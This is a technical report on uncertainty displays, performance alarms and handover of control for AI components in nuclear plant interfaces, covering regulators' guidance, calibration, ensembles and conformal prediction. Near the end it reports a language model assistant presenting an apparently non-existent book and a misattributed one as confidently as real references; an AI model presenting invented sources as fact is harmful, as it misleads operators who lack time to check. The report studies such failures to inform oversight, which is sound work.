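# Uncertainty displays, performance alarms and transfer of control for AI in nuclear plant interfaces

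## AI in nuclear plants and how operators meet it

A crew of licensed operators monitors and runs a nuclear power plant from its control room, using displays, alarms and controls known together as the human-system interface. Developers now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) components to the systems behind that interface. The behaviour of these components, such as neural networks and language models, comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. An AI component might name the likely cause of a disturbance or move a valve. Either way, the operators need to know how far to rely on it, when it has stopped working properly and how to take control from it.

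The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that AI in a plant may require new features that show uncertainty and "alarms to indicate questionable performance". They did not describe what such features should look like. Operating experience with AI in nuclear plants is also scarce, so designers have to take much of their evidence from other industries and from laboratory tasks.

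### The crew and the protection system

On a typical shift, reactor operators work the controls and a senior operator directs them. US plants add an engineer who advises on unusual events. For most of the shift the plant runs at steady power, and the crew watches it, tests equipment and makes small adjustments. When a disturbance occurs, the crew has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose the right procedure, carry it out and check that the plant responds as expected.

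Displays show measurements such as pressure, temperature and water level. Alarms draw attention to a measurement that has crossed a limit or a machine that has changed state. Procedures set out what to do step by step, and operators follow them closely. In the emergency procedures of many plants, the crew first confirms that the reactor has shut down and that the safety equipment has started. Diagnostic steps then lead to one procedure for a leak of reactor coolant, another for a broken steam line, and so on. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew loses time working through steps meant for a different event until a later check exposes the mistake.

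The protection system is separate from all this. Several independent channels of sensors measure the same quantities and compare them with fixed limits. When enough channels, commonly two out of four, detect that a limit has been passed, the system cuts the power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and in most designs the rods fall into the core under gravity. Operators call this a trip. They can trip the reactor themselves at any time, but neither they nor an AI component outside the protection system has an ordinary control that would keep the rods up once the measurements have passed the limits.

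So an AI that misleads the crew should not be able to keep a reactor running beyond its limits. It can still do harm, because fuel keeps producing heat after a trip, at first about 6% of full power, and someone has to make sure cooling continues. The protection system starts emergency equipment automatically, but the crew has to work out which event caused the trip and steer the recovery.

### What AI does in plants in late 2026

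Most of the AI now in US plants searches documents. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups announced that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) would be available across the US fleet (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). One part of NIVA uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other deals with operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). A troubleshooting assistant would bring the software closer to the crew's own work. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that one was in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

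According to an October 2026 report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered the chance that year to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted. Nuclearn, another supplier, counted more than 65 US partners. The products described have more modest uses than these figures suggest. They search large databases, help staff file documents with the government faster and trace how a plant solved an old problem. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said that he did not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or the long term. He has a product to sell to a cautious industry, but the published descriptions of NIVA are consistent with what he said.

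Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) reports in *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* that Diablo Canyon in California was the first US plant to use generative AI, and that the models there speed up document search. The programmes of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list other uses. In 2021 the utility Exelon presented its work on automating the corrective action programme, in which plant staff log defects and decide how urgent they are. In 2025 the reactor vendor Westinghouse presented an AI application for visual inspections. The titles of these talks show that the companies were working on such tools, but don't establish that any plant depends on them. None of these accounts describes AI with access to reactor controls.

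Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed a fault-diagnosis tool for plant operators called PRO-AID. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the laboratory plans to offer it to new and old plants. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes an Argonne system with a language model that operators can question about the plant and its sensors. Engineers who tested it at a facility for sodium-cooled reactor components said it had diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault. The article took this as a sign that the system can be trusted in complex settings, but one fault in a test facility is weak evidence for that. A reviewer would want to know how often the tool misses faults, how often it raises false alarms, and how a crew under time pressure acts on its answers.

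Researchers are also studying AI for control. Idaho National Laboratory gave a presentation on autonomous operation of advanced reactors at the NRC's September 2025 workshop. Nearly all of this reporting concerns the United States, so it does not show what plants in China, South Korea or Europe have installed.

### How much the AI decides

The three regulators distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation performs a specific task by preset rules, and their example is the reactor protection system. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The NRC divides the range between them into four levels: insight, where AI informs people; collaboration, where it advises them; operation, where it controls equipment under their supervision; and full autonomy, where it acts with little or no human involvement. What operators need to know changes with the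 level.

| What the AI does | Example | What operators need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Finds past reports of a similar pump fault | Where the text comes from, and whether it is current and applies to their plant |
| Advises | Names the likely cause of a disturbance | How likely the answer is to be right, what else could explain the readings, and what would confirm it |
| Controls within limits | Moves a valve inside a permitted range | Whether it is in control now, what it is aiming for, how close it is to its limits, and how to take over |
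| Acts autonomously | Plans and carries out a change of reactor power | What it will do next, what would make it call for a person, and how long that person would have |

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use a model with two axes, the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Where failure could seriously affect safety, they distinguish uses by whether a person can check the AI's output before it is acted on. Tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems usually allow such a check, although an unnoticed error could still do great damage. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms may leave no time for one. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

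The time available to check an AI's advice matters as much as the AI's formal role. Operators can in principle check what an advisory AI recommends, but if they have two minutes to act and the check takes five, the advice works much like a command.

The regulators also warn about AI that looks unimportant but can indirectly affect safety systems. For example, a plant might use AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. Less maintenance may cause more spurious turbine trips, which cause more reactor trips, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

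### A diagnosis aid and a feedwater controller

Two invented AI components, one that advises and one that controls, help explain these problems. Both concern the steam generators of a pressurised water reactor, the most common reactor type. All their numbers are illustrative.

Pumps drive hot water from the reactor core through thousands of narrow tubes inside a tall vessel called the steam generator. Water around the outside of the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. Feedwater pumps replace the water that boils away. The tubes carry heat out of the reactor water and keep that water, which is radioactive, separate from the clean steam.

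The *diagnosis aid* reads the plant's sensors and names the likely abnormal event. In an illustrative case, its engineers trained it on simulator runs of eight kinds of event, and during a disturbance it might display "steam generator tube rupture, 85%". The 85% is a confidence score, a number the AI attaches to its output. It may not equal the chance that the output is correct.

In a tube rupture, high-pressure reactor water escapes through a broken tube into the steam side. Reactor pressure falls, radiation rises in the steam line, and the water level in the damaged steam generator tends to rise. If a pipe breaks inside the containment building instead, reactor pressure also falls, but radiation and humidity rise in the building. The two events can look alike early on, but they call for different actions. After a tube rupture, the crew must find and isolate the damaged steam generator before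 it releases much radioactive steam. The crew can check the aid's answer against the steam-line radiation reading, if they think to do so and the monitor works.

The *feedwater controller* is a neural network that sets a valve to keep the water level in one steam generator at 50% of the measured range. The permitted band is 35% to 65%, and the protection system trips the reactor if the level falls to 20%. These figures are illustrative. A conventional controller is the fallback. The AI cannot move the control rods or change anything in the protection system.

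The water level in a steam generator is hard to hold steady. If it drops too far, the steam generator removes less heat and the reactor trips. If it climbs too far, steam carries water droplets towards the turbine, where they can damage the blades. The level reading can also mislead briefly. When the turbine draws more steam, pressure in the steam generator falls and the bubbles in the boiling water expand, so the indicated level rises even though the steam generator is losing water. This effect is called swell. Adding cold feedwater collapses bubbles, so the indicated level falls at first, an effect called shrink. A controller that responded to the level alone would start by moving the feedwater valve the wrong way. Conventional controllers guard against this by also comparing the flow of steam out with the flow of feedwater in.

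An operator who glances at the screen during a power change may therefore see the valve move in what looks like the wrong direction. The AI may be handling swell correctly or failing, and for roughly the first half-minute the operator may not be able to tell which from the level trace alone.

### Wrong answers without a fault

Conventional equipment can also confuse operators, but someone can usually read its logic. As CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out, reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and recognise when one is not working as expected. They are trained to trust the meters and alarms on their panels because these are reliable and because an unexpected reading is usually easy to check against another instrument. A failed level sensor often reads off the scale or differs from neighbouring sensors, and either can trigger an alarm.

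An AI component can be wrong while every part of it is working. Suppose a small leak occurs of a kind that was missing from the diagnosis aid's training runs. All the sensors read within range and the computer passes its self-tests, but the network can only output one of the eight events it was trained on, so it displays "tube rupture, 91%" (illustrative). There is no broken part to report, and the answer looks just like a correct one. The feedwater controller could go wrong in a similar way if its training data all came from one valve and the plant then replaced that valve with one that responds more slowly.

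AI differs from older software in degree. A conventional controller can also contain a design error that no self-test will catch, but an engineer can trace the rules from input to output and find it. The three regulators judged in 2024 that nobody could do this clearly for AI. They added that no method existed for quantifying how likely an AI component was to fail, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. They proposed relying on the surrounding design for safety instead, for instance on a simple conventional device that keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range. Such a device would stop the feedwater controller from opening the valve too far. It would help much less with the diagnosis aid, because each of the eight possible answers is an acceptable output and the danger is in showing the wrong one.

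That leaves the people as a safeguard, and they can fail in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. A crew may act on a wrong diagnosis, or overlook a fault because the AI did not flag it. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after it has raised false alarms or made a few visible mistakes. The regulators described both without using either term. They were especially concerned about complacency, because people have little reason to watch an AI that usually works well, and if they stop watching, they are no longer an effective backup when it fails.

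Suppose, for illustration, that the diagnosis aid names the right event in 90 disturbances out of 100, and that the crew without it would be right in 80. A crew that accepted all the aid's right answers and corrected half of its ten errors would be right in 95. If it corrected those five errors but also overruled ten right answers, it would be right in only 85, fewer than if it always followed the aid. General advice to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, cannot get the crew to 95. The crew needs something that separates the doubtful answers from the sound ones during the disturbance.

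### What regulators have written so far

A US reviewer assessing such an interface starts from NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for checking control room designs against what is known about human performance. The current version is Revision 4, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). It has 15 sections in four parts. Part I covers the basic elements: information displays, how users interact with them, and analog displays and controls. Part II covers whole systems, including alarms, computer-based procedures and automation. Part III covers workstations and workplaces. Part IV includes maintainability and what happens when the interface or the instrumentation degrades.

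No section title in Revision 4 mentions AI. The revision added a section on combining the resources of an interface and made minor updates to five others. The sections most relevant to a failing AI, which cover alarms, automation and degraded conditions, are not among those five and keep the earlier guidance, with edits only for readability and format. A reviewer therefore has to apply to AI the guidance written for automation in general.

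The NRC had already commissioned the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor, to study whether the agency's rules could accommodate AI. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. In October 2024 it reported potential gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International summarised the institute's eight categories of gap. Many of the guides assume that a person carries out a test or an action that an AI might take over. Under training and human factors, the institute asked whether AI systems should include handover switches so that operators could take control in special circumstances, and whether operators should still train on controls they no longer use. It left both questions open. On fail-safe design, it said that a system should actively identify inputs very different from its training data, flag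 anomalous outputs and keep errors from spreading.

The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas needing clarification. That is true in that most requirements specify what must happen, not who or what must do it. But the framework gives a designer little help with the diagnosis aid, since a rule that permits a display does not define a good one. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a presentation by the NRC group that followed up the study, conceded that without guidance both applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

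The group weighed nine ways to provide guidance. It preferred new documents, from an informal desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on new rulemaking, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, or making no change. It advised proceeding in phases, beginning with specific uses such as online monitoring. The operator's side of the problem received little attention. Dennis listed training and human factors under "miscellaneous", and the four recommendations for guidance that the group took from the institute concern data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and the documentation of computations.

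The 2024 joint paper is the closest of the regulators' texts to a specification for the interface, though it states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. It asks developers to consider how people will monitor the AI, how the AI will monitor itself and how either will recognise that a person must step in. It also asks them to settle how control passes to the operator, and when and how the operator may hand it back. The feedwater controller's developers would need to answer each of these questions before a crew could use it. The UK regulator's later report on the characteristics of AI is particularly relevant to self-monitoring.

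As of early November 2026, the NRC's overview of its preparations for AI in the industry listed research, workshops and international papers, but no guidance specific to AI in plants. A joint study with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories that works through the evaluation of AI for condition monitoring was still a draft when its researchers presented it in March. The agency's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) covers the NRC's own use of AI.

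On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but does not require them to change existing regulations, according to the text printed by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The NRC is now rewriting its website to use the new terms, and explains in *Super Intelligence* (2026) that the old and new terms refer to the same technologies. Anyone looking for new NRC guidance on AI has to search for both.

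## Calculating an uncertainty worth showing

The percentage displayed beside each of the diagnosis aid's answers is the obvious guide to which ones are doubtful. How far it can be trusted depends on how the engineers calculated it. The easiest method, displaying the network's own output score, is also one of the least reliable.

### Noisy data and missing data

Early in a disturbance, before any radiation reading has changed, a tube rupture and a small coolant leak inside containment can look alike. Further training would not help the aid tell them apart, because the readings do not yet distinguish them. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from sensor noise or ambiguous situations, and waiting a minute or reading another instrument may resolve it.

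In another disturbance, the readings come from the kind of leak that was missing from the aid's training runs. They may be distinctive, but the network has no basis in its training data for interpreting them. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data of the right kind would reduce. When the readings are ambiguous, the crew should look for the measurement that separates the candidates, but if the event is outside the aid's training, they should set the aid aside and work through the diagnostic steps in their procedures.

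In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, trace a model's uncertainty to noise in the training data, gaps in its coverage, extrapolation beyond that data, a badly chosen model and randomness in the training process. They conclude that engineers can usually quantify only the combined effect. Some methods report two separate numbers, but designers should treat the split as an estimate.

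### Why the raw score measures neither

The diagnosis aid's last layer produces eight numbers, one per event. A function called softmax turns these numbers, written z, into scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pₖ is the score for event k, and the sum runs over all eight events. The formula only compares these events with one another, so the scores add up to 1, as probabilities would, even if the true event is not among them.

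They also depend on the gaps between the z values, which training tends to widen. With two candidates, a gap of 2 gives the leading event 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Training rewards the network for giving more probability to the right event, so even after it classifies nearly all its training runs correctly, it can still improve its training result by widening the gaps. A 98% may therefore reflect long training more than strong evidence. Inputs far from the training data can widen the gaps further. A pressure lower than any in the training runs may push the leading score closer to 100%, although the score should fall because the input is unfamiliar.

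A middling score is no easier to interpret, since 50% can result from ambiguous readings or from an unfamiliar event that resembles two familiar ones. The UK regulator's report on the characteristics of AI warns against reading such values as probabilities, but people still do it. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* (2024) describes a simulator run in which a diagnosis model identified a large pipe break with a confidence above 96%, and presents this as a sign of good diagnostic ability. The diagnosis was right, but one run can't show how often diagnoses with that confidence are right.

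### Measuring calibration

To find out, engineers need many cases whose true event they know and which they kept out of training. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. In a well-calibrated model the two agree. (Plant staff also use the word "calibration" for adjusting an instrument, which is a different matter.) The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps:

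ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, aₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and cₘ is the bin's average confidence. The illustrative result below is for the diagnosis aid, which correctly diagnosed 180 of 200 simulator runs.

| Confidence | Runs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 140 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
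| 70–90% | 40 | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Below 70% | 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, or 4.1 percentage points. Even with an ECE that sounds small, the top bin contains seven wrong answers where the scores implied about three, and these are the errors a crew is least likely to question.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the aid displayed 90% beside every answer, its ECE on these runs would be zero, but the display would not help the crew tell which answers to doubt. Engineers therefore also use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower Brier score is better. Always displaying 90% would give a Brier score of 0.09 here, and a confidence score that separated right answers from wrong ones well would give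 a lower one.

Furlong, Alsafadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift*, applied these measures to data from a working plant, Catawba Unit 1 in the United States. Their network predicted which fuel assemblies would have their power distorted by deposits on the fuel rods. It had a Brier score of 0.054, and adding Monte Carlo dropout, a method explained below, improved this only very slightly, to 0.052. Even with dropout, the model was somewhat overconfident at high probabilities.

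The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) applies to industrial machines. Engineers divide every z by a constant T, which they fit on held-back cases. With T = 2, the 98% in the two-candidate example becomes 88%. The leading event stays the same, so the aid makes as many errors as before. Temperature scaling corrects the average overconfidence on familiar kinds of case, but it doesn't help determine whether a new case is familiar.

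### Comparing many networks

An *ensemble* provides some information about uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then compare their outputs. The networks should give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but they often diverge where data are missing because nothing there constrains them to agree.

During a disturbance, four versions of the diagnosis aid's network can average 50% for tube rupture and 50% for a small coolant leak for two different reasons. If all four give 50% to each, the readings are ambiguous. If two give 98% to tube rupture and the other two give 98% to the leak, the training data were not enough to determine the diagnosis.

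Engineers can measure the difference with *entropy*, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two. The averaged answer has an entropy of 1 bit in both disturbances. The individual networks have an average entropy of 1 bit in the first and 0.14 bits in the second. Subtracting the networks' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged answer gives the *mutual information*, which measures how far the networks disagree. It is 0 bits in the first disturbance and 0.86 bits in the second. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection* uses entropy and mutual information in models that detect errors by nuclear plant operators.

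An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Its main weakness is that the networks share training data and design, so they can all be wrong in the same way. If every simulator run modelled a valve as opening instantly, all five networks would learn the same mistake and might make nearly identical wrong predictions about a valve that sticks.

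*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network. At each training step, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, a common way to stop a network memorising its data. This switching normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout continues it during prediction. The software runs the same input perhaps 50 times and measures the spread of the answers. Engineers train only one network, but each prediction takes 50 runs. The spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the engineers choose, so a wide spread may reflect that setting more than the data.

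A *Bayesian neural network* holds a probability distribution for each internal weight instead of a single value. The engineers choose a starting distribution, and the training data narrow it. For each prediction, the software draws many sets of weights and measures the spread of the results. Calculating the narrowed distribution exactly is impractical for all but the smallest networks, so the software fits a simpler one, which may be too narrow. Bayesian networks can also be less accurate. In *Native Fortran Implementation of TensorFlow-Trained Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an ordinary network predicting a reactor cooling limit had a relative error of 2.18% and a Bayesian one 3.05%. The Bayesian network had four hidden layers and the ordinary one had seven, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

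A *Gaussian process* works without a neural network. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, with a correlation that weakens as the inputs move apart. With one noise-free training point, the variance of a new prediction is s²(1 − r²), where s² is the variance before any data and r is the correlation between the new input and the training point. At r = 0.9 only 19% of the variance remains, and at r = 0 all of it does. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, which is what a designer wants. However, the assumed correlation may be wrong. A pump trip changes plant behaviour abruptly, and a model that assumes smooth change may predict a value on the wrong side of the jump with low uncertainty. The standard calculation also needs about a thousand times as much computing for ten times as many training points.

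Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 artificial data points whose true noise they knew. The noise was ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the ends. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates followed this pattern closely. Monte Carlo dropout and the Gaussian process gave nearly constant uncertainty across the range, and the Bayesian network did only slightly better.

They then predicted how neutron levels varied along the fuel assemblies of SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. The measurements had an error of about 7%, and the control rod positions in the data covered about 100 mm of a 600 mm range, unevenly. All the networks predicted the profiles well. The ensemble gave the narrowest 95% intervals and dropout the widest, with the Bayesian network in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may underestimate uncertainty where the data vary most.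 They did not report how often each method's intervals contained the measured value, so readers cannot tell from the comparison which width was right.

### A prediction set for the diagnosis aid

With *conformal prediction*, engineers supply that missing figure by choosing how often the true answer should be included. The method then calculates how wide an interval, or how long a list, has to be to meet that rate. It works with any model and needs no retraining. For the diagnosis aid, it replaces one event and a percentage with a *prediction set*, a list of events built to contain the true one at the chosen rate. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

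The engineers set aside 199 simulator runs that were not used in training. In the simplest version, called split conformal prediction, they run the finished aid on each one and record a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the aid gave to the true event. A higher score means the aid did worse on that run. For example, the score is 0.10 if the aid gave the true event a probability of 0.90, and 0.95 if it gave only 0.05. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) uses the same score for machine faults.

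Next they sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest. For n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 0.05, that is 200 × 0.95, or the 190th smallest score. The 199 scores divide the number line into 200 slots. If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to land in any slot, and 190 of the 200 slots lie at or below the threshold. So the true event's score stays within the threshold at least 95% of the time.

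Suppose the 190th score is 0.92. The aid then lists every event with a score of 0.92 or less, which means every event with a probability of at least 0.08. In a new disturbance, it gives the following outputs.

| Event | Probability from the aid | Score | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture | 0.62 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Small coolant leak | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Steam line break | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
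| Five other events together | 0.04 | At least 0.96 each | No |

The prediction set contains tube rupture and small coolant leak, so a useful check for the crew is the radiation readings in the steam line and the containment building. The set does not rule out a steam line break, because about one set in twenty will omit the true event, and nothing in the set shows when that has happened.

A short list can mislead too. The aid would probably list only tube rupture for the unfamiliar leak that it displayed as "tube rupture, 91%", since the other seven events share only 9%. The list can never be empty, because the eight probabilities add up to 1 and at least one must therefore be 0.125 or more, which is above the 0.08 cut-off. This means the prediction set cannot show that none of the eight events fits.

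### What the 95% covers

The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose nine in ten disturbances are easy to recognise, and the list contains the true event in 98% of them. The rest are small coolant leaks, for which the list contains the true event only 68% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%. This meets the guarantee, but when a crew faces a small leak, the list omits the true event nearly one time in three.

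The mix of calibration runs matters for the same reason. Engineers might simulate each of the eight events about equally often, but in a real plant some occur far more often than others.

One remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), on data for reactor physics calculations, describes this variant as Mondrian conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage within each group. Separate thresholds need far more data. Dividing the 199 runs among eight events leaves about 25 for each, and with 25 cases the rule for a 95% target selects the largest score. A single badly handled run would set the threshold for its event and could put that event on almost every list. With fewer than 19 cases of an event, the aid would have to list that event every time.

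The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Another 199 runs would have given a slightly different threshold, and the true coverage would usually fall between about 92% and 97.5%. The 199 cases must be separate disturbances. Readings one second apart in the same run are nearly identical, so 199 seconds from three runs would count for little more than three cases. If the aid refreshes its list every second, the 95% applies to the list at one chosen moment, and the chance that every list during a disturbance contains the true event is lower.

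### Conformal prediction in nuclear work

In 2025 Wu and colleagues knew of no nuclear application of conformal prediction, but several have appeared since, including *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026), on the swelling of reactor materials. The most detailed results concern critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which steam blankets a hot surface and cooling suddenly worsens. In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) used 22,872 laboratory measurements in heated tubes from a dataset the NRC published. Their network had a typical error of 10.1%, compared with the 36% they cite for a standard lookup table and 66% for an older formula.

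They calibrated the conformal intervals on 300 points, with a target coverage of 95%. They also trained networks to produce intervals directly by including either the expected error or the coverage in the training objective.

| Method | Prediction error | Average interval around the prediction | Test measurements inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | 10.1% | ±31.4% | 93.1% |
| Adaptive conformal | 10.1% | ±22.8% | 96.9% |
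| Network that also predicts its error | 10.8% | ±20.8% | 97.2% |
| Network trained for coverage | 10.1% | −19.2% to +28.7% | 96.0% |

Plain split conformal prediction gives every prediction the same margin, here ±302 kilowatts per square metre, which is too wide where the network is accurate and too narrow where it is not. The adaptive version trains another network to predict the size of the error and scales the margin accordingly. Its intervals were narrower on average and widened where one mechanism of boiling gives way to another, a region where an expert would expect larger errors. Adaptive intervals would also suit a feedwater controller that predicted the water level a minute ahead, since the level is far easier to predict at steady power than during swell.

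Cazzola and colleagues attribute the plain method's 93.1% coverage to its fixed margin, but chance could explain it just as well. With 300 calibration points, coverage typically varies by more than a percentage point between draws, and their 10,000 repetitions with 100 points showed the expected scatter. The plain method reached 95.1% on the full dataset, but that dataset includes the points used to train the network, so it is the weaker test.

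Intervals that a network learns directly can also fail. In one version of the coverage-trained network, the upper limit fell below the prediction in 598 cases, or 2.6% of the data. A simple check can catch this error, and designers should include one before the interface displays any interval.

### From the simulator to the plant

All of these guarantees require *exchangeability*, which means that the new cases resemble the calibration cases closely enough that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this to a stable, in-control manufacturing process, but a nuclear accident is close to the opposite of such a process.

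*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* notes that accidents are too rare to supply training data for diagnosis aids, so most studies rely on simulators. A simulator may leave out drifting sensors, a sticking valve or an operator who acts earlier than the simulated one. Suppose these differences lower the probabilities the aid gives to true events, so that 20% of their scores exceed 0.92 instead of 5%. Coverage then drops to 80% while the screen still shows 95%. Nobody would discover this from operating experience, because the plant might go decades without a tube rupture.

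More simulator runs would estimate the simulator's threshold more precisely but would not reduce the difference between the simulator and the plant. Engineers can instead calibrate on runs with drifting sensors, slower valves and different operator actions, or on a simulator that another team built. They can also compare simulated and recorded readings for ordinary events such as a reactor trip. These steps do not restore the mathematical guarantee for an accident that has never happened at the plant, so an accurate label would be "95% in simulator tests".

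It also helps to know how far a new case lies from the training data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports on a network that imitates an accident simulation. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the network's errors tended to grow with distance from the training data. During operation, a separate monitor should recognise inputs that lie far from that data.

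### Answers from a language model

The diagnosis aid chooses among eight events, so engineers can count how often it is right. But a language model that answers an operator's question in sentences can word the same answer in many ways. Each method of calculating the model's uncertainty has a different weakness.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a figure for the whole answer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so a longer answer looks less certain even if it is just as accurate. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect, but two wordings of the same diagnosis still divide the probability between them. More fundamentally, the figure measures how likely the text is given the model's training, so an error that appears in many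 documents can have a high probability.

Repeating the question does not require token probabilities, which many commercial products do not reveal. For *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory asked an assistant based on GPT-4o three nuclear questions, each in three wordings. They compared the answers by *cosine similarity*, which in its simplest form measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps.

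The answers about the purpose of trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, were consistent and 85% to 88% similar. The assistant gave the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in plants, as 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. The first and last answers scored 95% because only the number differed. The second was just as close in value but scored about 64% against the others because it included advice to consult a data sheet. So for a question about a number, the similarity score mostly reflected differences in wording. None of the answers mentioned that the stiffness depends strongly on temperature, falling to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F, although the assistant named temperature as the most important factor when asked directly.

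The last question was how stress affects the time operators take to complete control room actions. All three answers were that stress slows them down. Lybeck and colleagues point out that some kinds of acute stress make people faster but more prone to errors. The similarity was lower here, at 77% to 79%, but that didn't show what was missing. Consistent answers can share an omission, just as the members of an ensemble can share a mistake. The researchers also asked all versions of the question in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

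A model's own account of its confidence may be unreliable, although asking for it looks simpler still. The assistant described itself as "highly confident" about trash racks, and it was right. But when the researchers asked for the top five publications on microreactors, it presented an apparently non-existent book in the same polished style as real ones and credited another book to the wrong person. The titles it gave were about small chemical-processing devices, which are also called microreactors, rather than small nuclear reactors. A crew member with no time to look up the references would have had no reason to doubt them.

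Three questions to a model with an October 2023 knowledge cut-off illustrate these problems but cannot show how common they are in current models. In a larger test from another industry, *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) used language models to diagnose faults in wireless networks. The stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of draft values, however difficult the case. It scored 0.57 at picking out cases that needed review, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had built a replacement score from the validity of the evidence, the stability of repeated runs and agreement between models. This score varied much more from case to case, but it did not predict correctness either.

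A link to the procedure or instrument reading behind each statement would probably help a plant's crew more than any of these figures, because the crew can check the source.

### Deciding whether the figure reaches the operator

Engineers can use signal detection theory to test an uncertainty figure before any operator sees it. The theory measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from a general readiness to accept or reject answers. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using it to compare people's trust in a language model with how trustworthy the model is.

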